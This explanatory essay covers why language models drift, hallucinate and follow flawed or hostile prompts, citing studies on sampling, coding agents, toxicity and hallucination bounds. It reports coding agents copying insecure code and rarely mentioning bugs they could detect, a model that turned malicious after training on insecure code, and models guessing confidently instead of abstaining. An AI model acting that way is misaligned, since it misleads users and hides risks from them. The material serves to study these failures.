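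Models can recover from bad text, at least in some respects. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested this by giving a small model the beginning of a passage and scoring its continuation. The scores were less than 1% better when a human had written the beginning than when the model had, and the difference hardly grew as the beginnings lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Even after a string of random words, the model returned to recognisable English, though its text described somebody who had died "of mild cancer of the left foot".

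He and colleagues concluded that the field may have overestimated exposure bias, whereas Cao and colleagues found drift in much larger models. The two results are compatible, because a slow drift over 1,000 tokens may not show up within 60 words. The scores that He and colleagues used are also higher for wording that resembles human text, so a false statement can still score well.

Tasks with right answers allow a stricter test. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The researchers then edited the conversation to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong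 answers it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even those with more than 200 billion parameters.

Unlike the other models, Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on rewards for correct results may weaken the tendency to continue a text the way it began. Removing the reasoning from earlier turns may also help, since the model then works out each turn afresh. Telling the other models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

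Whether a model has recovered also depends on what counts as an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) analyses long outputs on the assumption that later tokens never undo an earlier mistake. This assumption suits a calculation that has to be right at every step, but it is too strict for an answer that recommends bleach and then tells the reader in the next sentence not to use it.

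### Removing the tail by truncation

If one odd token can derail a text, an obvious remedy is truncation, which stops the model from producing odd tokens. For each new token, the software selects a set of allowed tokens, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens. A fixed k is awkward because thousands of words may be reasonable after "The", but hardly any besides "House" are reasonable after "Barack Obama went to the White". Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, adapts the number of tokens to the context. It allows the most probable tokens, in order, until their total probability reaches p, often 0.9 or 0.95.

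Hewitt and colleagues explain why truncation works by treating a model as a mixture:

p_model = λ × p_true + (1 − λ) × q.

Here p_true is the distribution of human text, q is a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. The q term is a hedge, called smoothing, that protects the model from huge penalties. If q makes up 1% of the mixture and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, it adds only about one in five million to each token's probability, which enlarges the tail. Truncation is meant to remove q and keep the tokens that people might use.

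The danger of smoothing shows in a much simpler model, which predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four words in its training text. With uniform smoothing added, a passage about a metabolic disorder turns into a jumble containing "Gareth", "Volvo" and "prostate". Once a stray word appears, the last four words are a combination that never occurred in the training text, so the next prediction comes only from the smoothing. A neural network does better because it can use what it has learned from similar contexts.

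On this view top-p often removes too much. GPT-2-large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 rules out every other Donald. Hewitt and colleagues propose η-sampling (eta-sampling), which allows every token whose probability is above

η = min(ε, √ε × e^(−H)),

where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution and ε is a small number such as 0.0009. With that ε, the threshold starts to fall when the uncertainty exceeds that of a choice among about 33 equally likely tokens. In 294 comparisons of long texts, people preferred the η-sampling ending in 53% and the top-p ending in 40%. They still preferred human endings to both.

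The limescale example shows how much the choice of method can matter for safety:

| Method | water | salt | bleach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.901 | 0.099 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.901 | 0.099 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| η-sampling, ε = 0.0009 | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 |

Top-k and top-p remove "bleach", but η-sampling keeps it because a probability of 1 in 1,000 is too high to look like smoothing. A method designed to recover the variety of human writing will also recover some of its mistakes. Hewitt and colleagues noticed a similar difference with a list of countries and their capitals. Top-p allowed only the correct capital, while η-sampling also allowed other words, so they suggest that top-p may be better for answering questions.

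Pushing further towards the most probable text brings a different problem, because the most probable text can be atypical. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Locally Typical Sampling* with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The single most likely result of 100 flips is 100 heads, but anyone who saw that would be astonished. In one set of translation experiments they cite, the most probable translation was usually an empty one. Their method allows tokens whose negative log probability is close to the entropy, so it can exclude tokens that are too predictable as well as those that are too surprising. It reduced repetition in summaries and stories.

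All of these methods reduce variety somewhat. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature brought the entropy down to the right level but made the model worse at predicting human text. They needed a similar temperature for small and large models, which fits their finding that larger models drift almost as much as small ones.

### Harmful answers made of probable tokens

Truncation examines one token at a time, but harm often depends on the whole answer. In an earlier example, an answer needed ten even choices in a row. It would pass through any of the filters in the table unless k or p were very small, which is unlikely. Truncation can even make such an answer more likely, by about 11% if it removes 1% of the probability at each of the ten steps and rescales the rest.

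Setting a probability threshold for the whole text instead wouldn't work, because almost any long text is improbable. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) reports that in long, open-ended generation even the most probable output of Llama-3.1-8B had an average probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹³.

Truncation also depends on Hewitt and colleagues' assumption that errors are spread thinly over the vocabulary. The wrong dose in the drug example does not fit this assumption, because the extra probability is concentrated on one fluent alternative. If that alternative has a probability of 10%, top-p at 0.95 will normally keep it. Hewitt and colleagues say it is very hard to work out which whole texts their methods rule out, and warn that truncation may stop a model from discussing names and topics that are already rare.

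Cao and colleagues describe a method that takes account of text further ahead. It raises the probability of each candidate token to the power 1 + α, multiplies the result by e^(−αH), and then rescales the probabilities. H is now the entropy of everything that would follow that token, so a positive α makes tokens less probable if they lead to high-entropy text. Cao and colleagues prove that the method can correct the entropy without making the model worse at predicting human text, provided that another model can predict H accurately. The method is not yet practical, because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token. It would also do little to make "bleach" less probable if the model would follow it with clear, confident cleaning instructions, because the entropy after that word would be low.

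## How flawed or hostile prompts change what is likely to follow

A prompt can make a harmful answer more likely even if the model predicts human text without error. People who make one mistake in a text tend to make others, so a model that predicts their writing well must treat further mistakes as more likely after the first.

### A flawed opening as evidence

Suppose that 1% of authors are careless. A careless author writes a flawed opening half of the time, and a careful author writes one 0.5% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the author of a flawed opening is careless:

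P(careless | flawed) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005) = 0.005 / 0.00995 ≈ 0.50.

The weight on careless authors, p(a | c) in the author-mixture formula, has risen from 1% to about 50%. If only careless authors write a dangerous continuation, and they do so 10% of the time, its probability rises about fiftyfold, from 0.1% to 5%. If careful authors also write it once in a thousand times, its probability rises about 25-fold, from 0.2% to 5.1%.

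The weights shift this much because a careless author is 100 times as likely as a careful one to write a flawed opening. A mistake that both make equally often would not shift the weights. A second flaw with the same 100-to-1 ratio would raise the careless author's weight from 50% to 99%, while a clean opening would only lower it from the original 1% to 0.5%.

In a chat, the question and the answer have different writers, so the calculation applies less directly. A misspelt question is evidence about the person asking, and it makes a careless answer more likely only if careless questions are more often followed by careless answers in the training text. A mistake in the answer itself is stronger evidence that the rest will be careless, because the same person is writing it.

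### Buggy examples in the prompt

OpenAI researchers tested flawed prompts in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, a version of GPT further trained on code from GitHub. They used 158 short programming problems and wrote subtly buggy solutions to 30 of them. Before each problem, they gave Codex three examples with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no examples. They sampled at a temperature of 0.2.

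Codex wrote buggy code more often after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was larger in larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. Because the same model wrote better code after correct examples, the researchers conclude that Codex is better described as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to help the user.

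The researchers think it is unlikely that the buggy examples confused Codex much by being unfamiliar, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they chose common kinds of bug, such as loops that run one step too many. The examples also came from other problems, so Codex couldn't have copied a wrong answer from them, although it could have imitated the kind of mistake.

### The same effect in current coding agents

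Codex is now five years old, but much newer systems behave similarly. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested five language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, as coding agents that read and edit the files of a software project.

The researchers chose 20 places in real C and C++ projects where the original code had a known memory bug. They removed the code at each place and asked the agent to write it again. The agent got the same task in two versions of each project, which differed in whether similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check, such as a test that stops the program reading past the end of a block of memory. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and a known attack didn't trigger the bug.

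All five agents succeeded less often in the insecure version, by between 25 and 49 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%, with 100 attempts at each version. A general reminder to follow good security practice raised its scores to 100% and 68%, which reduced the gap to 32 points.

As with Codex, the models could have done better. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents found the bug in about 70% of cases. But they seldom mentioned it unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of the bug in 11.8% of its vulnerable implementations, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

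In a second experiment, three agents wrote a web application in a folder next to up to five finished ones that the new application didn't need. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of new ones that were correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with having no existing applications, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Secure ones raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share by 9 points, so at least 9% of the applications it wrote without any others in the folder were incorrect or insecure. Because these failures are common, we can't tell from the results how much a flawed prompt would multiply a failure that normally happens once in a million answers.

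Sun and colleagues also tested neighbours with kinds of vulnerability that didn't apply to the new application, and these had only small and inconsistent effects. The agents therefore seem mostly to copy particular patterns, since inferring a generally careless author should have made bugs of every kind more common. An inference about authors could still be part of the explanation, because a programmer may understand some kinds of attack but not others. One flaw would then be strong evidence of more flaws of the same kind but weak evidence of any others.

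*SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, however, concludes that models did not pick up vulnerabilities from insecure code in the prompt. It used single functions of at most 2,000 characters. Sun and colleagues found a much larger gap when agents needed the surrounding code for their task than when they could ignore it, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven older models real Java programs up to the line where a programmer had once made a mistake. GPT-4 completed 12% of these lines correctly, compared with 30% of ordinary lines. But 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, rising to 83% for GPT-4o, so the models may have memorised the faulty lines. The code before each line was also not necessarily flawed.

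### Toxic prompts and innocent ones

The best-known early test for hostile text is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and used the first halves as prompts. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored texts from 0 to 1 for toxicity, defined as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to make people leave a discussion. The score approximates the probability that a text is toxic, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as toxic.

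They drew 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt and recorded the highest score among them. The average of these highest scores, called the expected maximum toxicity, was 0.75 for GPT-3 after toxic prompts and 0.52 after non-toxic ones. At least one of the 25 continuations was toxic for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones. The other four models had similar results.

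A 50% chance of at least one toxic text in 25 means that about 2.7% of samples are toxic if all prompts are alike, and a higher average share if they differ. Judging a model by the worst of 25 texts therefore makes toxicity look more common than it would to a user who reads one answer.

A non-toxic prompt can also be good evidence of a hostile source. Toxic sentences are rare online, so Gehman and colleagues deliberately took equal numbers of sentences from four ranges of toxicity. Many of the non-toxic prompts must therefore have come from sentences with a toxic second half. Among the 1,225 prompts that drew a highly toxic continuation from all five models, the harmless-looking ones often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of". At least a tenth of the 1,225 came from unreliable news sites or from forums that Reddit had banned or restricted.

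In the original human sentences, a more toxic first half tended to be followed by a slightly less toxic second half (a correlation of −0.08), whereas the models' continuations became more toxic as the prompts did. *GLaM* (2021), a report on a large Google model, used 10,000 of the prompts and again found that the toxicity of continuations closely followed that of the prompts. It attributes this to the prompt influencing models too strongly, which would make it an error rather than just faithful prediction. The comparison with people is unreliable, though, because choosing sentences by their overall toxicity can itself produce a negative correlation between the halves.

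These models were far less capable than current ones, and most had no post-training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that harmful answers in a prompt can affect some models' answers on unrelated subjects, mainly when the prompt presents them as behaviour to continue. The same kind of material did not have this effect when the prompt presented it as evidence to consult. This fits the Bayesian account, since a quoted insult is much stronger evidence about the person quoted than about whoever writes next.

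### Prompts that describe something very improbable

A prompt can describe a rare event even if it contains no mistakes or insults. Hubinger and colleagues treat conditioning as reasoning backwards from a text to the states of the world most likely to have produced it. In their example, a model is given a text saying that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, the model might infer that he has gone home to his family. If it also had information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it would have to infer another cause, such as an earthquake.

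A strange explanation for a prompt can become the most probable one when every ordinary explanation fits badly. Suppose that strange circumstances have a prior probability of one in a million, and that a certain prompt would appear with probability 1 in 100 under those circumstances but only 1 in a billion under ordinary ones. The strange explanation then has a weight of 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸, against about 10⁻⁹ for the ordinary one. The prompt has raised the probability of strange circumstances from one in a million to about 91%, and a good predictor would continue the text accordingly.

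A long prompt doesn't cause this just by being long, because only the ratio between explanations matters.

Hubinger and colleagues worry about a prompt that presents a complete solution, supposedly written today, to the problem of making advanced AI safe. They suggest that a predictor might assign this such a low probability that it infers a hostile superintelligence has tricked everyone. But they also note that the predictor might instead infer that safety research had advanced further, a less strange explanation that limits how odd the continuation should be.

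An improbable text may simply be fiction or a joke. Hubinger and colleagues note that a post called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" could easily be an April Fools' joke, and they suggest adding text that rules this out, such as detailed reviews from other sources. The same problem could affect someone who describes a real but bizarre emergency. If most such descriptions in the training text come from stories, the model may continue with the kind of advice that works in a story.

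There is little direct evidence that models infer strange circumstances from flawed or hostile prompts. Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the heading (ARC is a research group), it wrote an introduction that claimed to present one. Each result was a single output at temperature zero. The results show that the apparent source of a text affects its continuation, but they don't test whether the model makes this inference.

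### Whether assistants still predict documents

Much of this reasoning treats a model as a predictor of documents, but developers train assistants to do something other than predict documents. A helpful assistant should treat buggy code as something to fix. Kang and colleagues argue that an assistant's personality should also depend little on the prompt.

The coding agents had all been through post-training and still copied insecure code. This is limited evidence for document prediction, because post-training itself may have taught the agents to follow existing patterns, since programmers usually want new code to match the code around it. When asked afterwards, the agents attributed about three quarters of their vulnerable choices to following similar code elsewhere. Those answers may not describe what happened inside the model, and they are consistent with both document prediction and a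 habit learned in post-training.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who all work at Anthropic, defend a different reply to the objection in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). On their account, a model learns in pretraining to simulate many real and fictional characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant, and the model's answers are mostly predictions of what this character would write. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the assistant as assembled from fragments of many speakers and warns that it may have values nobody intended as a result.

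In the earlier calculation, suppose that post-training, by selecting a character, reduces the share of careless characters from 1% to 1 in 100,000. A flawed opening that a careless character is 100 times as likely to write would raise that share to about 1 in 1,000. Careless answers would still be rare, but about 100 times as common as without the flawed opening. A flaw in the user's text may be much weaker evidence about the Assistant.

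Some evidence for selection comes from training that has unexpectedly broad effects. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, and the model then expressed a desire to harm people. This broader change disappeared when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Bayes' rule would predict that difference, because unrequested insecure code is evidence of a malicious or incompetent writer, while a well-meaning writer might supply it on request.

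Research on models' internal workings provides further support. Marks and colleagues describe 2025 work by Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere on "persona vectors", which are patterns in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Strengthening a pattern brings out the corresponding trait. System prompts, examples in the prompt and further training can all shift these patterns, which suggests that hostile prompts and hostile training data work partly through the same mechanism.

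*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for such patterns in 17 versions of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, saved during its pretraining, and found that they appeared early and then remained stable. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that base models encode emotion as well as their instruction-tuned versions do. Both results indicate that post-training reuses what the model already has, but they don't establish that everything an assistant writes comes from one selected character.

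Marks and colleagues also cite a study that found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal values along which the Assistant lies close to helpful, professional human characters. In some conversations, such as emotional ones, the model moved away from the Assistant's end of this axis and behaved less like an assistant. A prompt may therefore weaken the selection of the Assistant without requesting anything harmful.

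Outside the usual chat format, assistants often go back to continuing documents. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given only the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats", without the markers that show a user is speaking, it treated the sentence as part of a computer file and wrote the rest. Even inside a chat, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote many lines of a Python program in reply to a message containing only the word "prompt" in curly brackets.

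**Evidence against selection as the whole explanation.** In another experiment, Marks and colleagues wrote a user message in which a coin flip would decide between two tasks. Heads meant a problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. They stopped the text just before the result and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%, which is correct for a fair coin.

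The coin flip was part of the user's text, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other text, or that the model is now more likely to produce stories that go the way the Assistant would prefer. They also cite studies that found some internal features only in post-trained models, though in one case these made up under 1% of the total.

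In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the assistants picked up traits from characters who resembled them. The stories contained no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like, so Marks and colleagues' account of training as evidence about the Assistant needs a further step to explain this result, such as similarity between characters.

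The account is also hard to refute, because Marks and colleagues attribute many answers that a human wouldn't give to the model's limited ability to play its part. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They suggest that the model was combining two expectations of the Assistant, that it says "No" to trick questions and that it knows arithmetic. This explanation is plausible, but an account that allows for such failures can't predict which prompts will cause them.

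## Why innocent questions can receive false answers

A language model can give a false answer even to a well-formed, polite question. It may repeat a mistaken belief that many people have written down, in which case it is predicting human text accurately. It may also invent a specific fact, such as a date of birth, that no source states, usually because it has learned what kind of answer people give without learning the answer itself.

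### Repeated misconceptions

For *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. They call a false answer that has a high probability in the training text an "imitative falsehood". They tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

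The models answered by greedy decoding, and the researchers judged the answers. Any answer that avoided a false claim, including "No comment", counted as truthful. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged accuracy, was truthful on 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access was truthful on 94%.

Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model explained what a mirror is, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The filtering biased the results against the largest GPT-3, but the same trend appeared in another family of models. Larger models also did better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception. This suggests that the larger models had learned people's mistakes more thoroughly.

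That trend has since ended. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance, and that even base models now seemed to improve with size. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, so post-training probably helps.

High scores on the multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA are weak evidence, though. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. Its replacement offers one true and one false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara et al., 2026) told these apart with 68.9% accuracy, again without the questions, using six surface features. The main one was the number of negations, which are naturally more common in true answers about misconceptions. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of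 AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also cites evidence of contamination, the presence of test material in training data.

GPT-3 gave its imitative falsehoods under greedy decoding, so they don't come from the tail.

### Invented facts

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn. There is no popular misconception about his birthday for the model to repeat. Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations.

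A model would never make up a false answer if it exactly matched the distribution of true human statements, recited random training documents, or always answered "I don't know", but the last two would predict new text badly. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates this conflict with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. To predict text well, a model has to expect sentences like this about people and meals it has never read about. If it generates such sentences, most of them will be false.

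### Calibration and facts seen once

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend the idea to generated facts. Let p(y) be the probability that a human document states y, and g(y) the probability that the model's document does. The model is calibrated if, for every value z, the statements with g(y) = z have an average p(y) of z. It can be calibrated without distinguishing true statements from false ones. For example, if it can't tell 365 possible dates apart, it can give them all the same probability, as long as their total probability matches the total in human documents.

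The bound also uses the share of facts seen exactly once:

MF = (number of facts that appear exactly once in training) / n,

where n is the number of training documents. The argument then has four steps.

1. By the Good–Turing rule, MF estimates the probability that the next human document states a fact that is missing from the training text.
2. A calibrated model must give unseen statements about that much probability in total, or more.
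3. The facts are arbitrary, so nothing in the training text indicates which unseen statements are true.
4. False statements far outnumber true ones, so nearly all of this probability falls on false ones.

With 99% probability, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 6.2/√n.

It assumes that documents are independent draws from an unchanging distribution, that each states at most one fact, and that everything in them is true. It also assumes that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. The model generates text without a prompt.

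Kalai and colleagues reach a more general result by comparing writing with judging. Consider a test in which half the items are valid human texts and half are random draws from a set E of plausible errors. (They leave out ill-formed text, which models also tend to make too probable.) The model serves as a judge that accepts an item if its own probability for that item is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. If the judge gets a share m of the items wrong, then

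error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and human writing give to the accepted items.

Suppose the judge accepts a tenth of the errors. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so it must generate errors at least a tenth of the time. Suppose instead that the judge rejects valid texts that make up a tenth of human writing. If δ is small, about a tenth of the model's output must also be rejected items. The valid items among these are few and each is improbable, so most of that output must be errors. Each kind of mistake affects only half of the test, which explains the factor of 2.

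Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the accepted items had too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities by a constant would lower the training penalty.

### When 20% of birthdays appear once

In an example from Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. In the theorem, the percentage appearing once is a share of statements, not of people. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 birthday statements. Fifty famous people account for 800 of them, with 16 each, and 200 other people appear once each. Although 80% of the people appear once, the relevant share is 200 of the 1,000 statements, or 20%.

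For arbitrary facts with prompts, the theorem gives, with 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share seen once, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. A birthday has 364 wrong answers. With only 1,000 statements the third term exceeds 1 and the bound is useless. With 100 million statements in the same proportions, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%, less δ. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in this case, so the bound is close to the best possible.

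The 2023 formula would give no useful bound for birthdays, because 300/364 is already 0.82. It suits facts with far more false alternatives, such as citations.

The people who appeared once in the training data indicate how often new text will mention somebody the model has never read about. The model has to guess such a person's birthday, and 364 of the 365 dates are wrong. The wrong answers need not be about the people who appeared once, because the model may have memorised their birthdays.

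### The silence of people who don't know

This theorem holds even if the training text contains "I don't know", and a calibrated model will write that phrase about as often as people do. But people rarely write about things they don't know. For example, a relative may put someone's birthday in an obituary, while the millions of people who don't know the date publish nothing about it.

Suppose 1,000 people read a forum post asking for an obscure person's birthday. Ten know it, and all of them reply. About ten of the other 990 write "no idea", so about half of the replies admit ignorance, although 99% of the readers don't know the answer. A model that has learned how people reply, but not the birthday, will give a date about half the time, and the date will almost always be wrong, even though nobody on the forum gave a wrong date. In the author-mixture formula, p(a | c) covers only people who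 wrote something, so the model can imitate the confidence of informed authors without having their knowledge.

Users also ask a deployed model about things that hardly anyone has written about. The 20% in the birthday example applies when users' questions come in the same proportions as the training text. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is unrealistic and expect higher error rates without it. For example, if 60% of users' questions concerned people missing from the training text, a model that always gave a date would get about 60% wrong.

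Some evidence suggests that learning to predict text doesn't by itself teach a model to express uncertainty about unfamiliar topics. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only on Classical Chinese. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones. Yet it expressed uncertainty less often when answering unfamiliar questions (3.5% of answers) than familiar ones (8.3%). Chen and colleagues suggest that it had learned a polite formula, "this foolish minister does not know", which officials used before giving a detailed answer.

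Chen and colleagues call that difference only suggestive, because the measurements came from successive stages of one training run. None of the seven other small models they tested, in English and Japanese, learned to signal ignorance either. The researchers conclude that a model needs explicit training to do so, but their experiments included no post-training.

### What the bounds leave open

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those tools cover and reply "I don't know" to the rest. The bounds apply to models that stay calibrated to their training text, as base models tend to, and post-training can change that calibration. If people in the birthday collection always gave a date, a model that admitted ignorance about every unseen person would make no errors, and its δ would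 be about 20%. Such a model is miscalibrated only in the sense that it admits ignorance more often than the people whose text it learned from.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala caution that their theorem concerns a different kind of calibration.

The bounds also cover only arbitrary facts, which no rule could predict. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example that *The Shining* came out in 1977. Arithmetic follows rules, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get it wrong. They make the same point about published articles, because the training text usually mentions each one several times. Invented references therefore need another explanation, such as a model too small to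 store every title.

Some errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and found one.

The size of the bound also depends on the assumptions. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, separates the claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the claim that its hallucination rate is close to the probability of unseen facts. If unseen facts may differ in expected frequency, the error term grows with the number of training documents, and a large enough collection makes the bound vacuous. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. The weights on facts seen once and on miscalibration varied considerably with the model and the data, so they drew only qualitative conclusions.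 Knowing that 20% of facts appear once therefore isn't enough to predict an assistant's error rate.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but many tests discourage it. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, guessing is always the better choice. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

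They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability q of being right then has an expected score of

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when q is greater than t. "I don't know" always scores zero.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5 (lose 1) | t = 0.9 (lose 9) |
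|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.995 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show the effect of ordinary scoring. According to IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, OpenAI's o4-mini appeared more accurate than a small GPT-5 model but guessed far more often and was wrong 75% of the time. The GPT-5 model abstained more and made fewer mistakes.

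This comparison supports changing the scores, but it doesn't prove that scoring caused the guessing, since the two models differed in other ways. People's preferences may also contribute to the guessing. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that found post-training preference data was biased against hedged answers.

### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, deducts points for invented answers. It has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software. A model's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly, so abstaining lowers the rate. Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato*, an Italian news article from 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest share at the time, but had a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore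 got about 37% of all the questions wrong and abstained on about 6%. Claude Opus 4.7's hallucination rate was 36%.

By November 2026 the best rate was far lower. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a rate of 4.2% for an unreleased Google model on version 1.1 of the test. This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the definition hasn't changed, at most about 2.3% of all the model's answers were wrong. The new version makes a direct comparison with GPT-5.5 uncertain, but the result suggests that a model can answer many questions correctly and still abstain when it lacks the answer.

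Web search also reduces false answers. HalluHard, a test of three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, checks whether cited sources exist and support the model's claims. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. On research questions, search cut faulty references from 38.6% to 7%, but 29.5% of claims still weren't supported by their cited source, down from 83.9%. Kalai and colleagues write that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing.

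### Common errors and rare harm

Many of these errors are common, such as wrong birthdays for people the model has no information about. A few test questions would reveal the problem, and most wrong birthdays do little harm.

Invented court cases are more costly. Voss reports that a public tracker listed 1,598 US court cases involving fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One order imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases. These counts depend on how many lawyers use the models and how many fabrications people notice, so they don't measure the models' error rate.

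A harmful false answer can be rare because few people ask the question that leads to it. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 questions is about a child's dose of an obscure drug, that the model invents a dose 40% of the time, and that a quarter of the invented doses are dangerous. Then 1 in 100,000 answers is dangerous, although anyone who tested that question repeatedly would soon get a dangerous answer.

A false answer can also be rare because the model nearly always answers correctly, as when 1 of 200 texts about drug X gives the wrong dose. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that a model gets right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports a top score of 92.4%. If the test asked each question 100 times, and every question were equally likely to go wrong, that score would correspond to about one wrong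 answer in 1,300. Asking each question once would usually miss such errors, even on a question where a wrong answer could injure someone.

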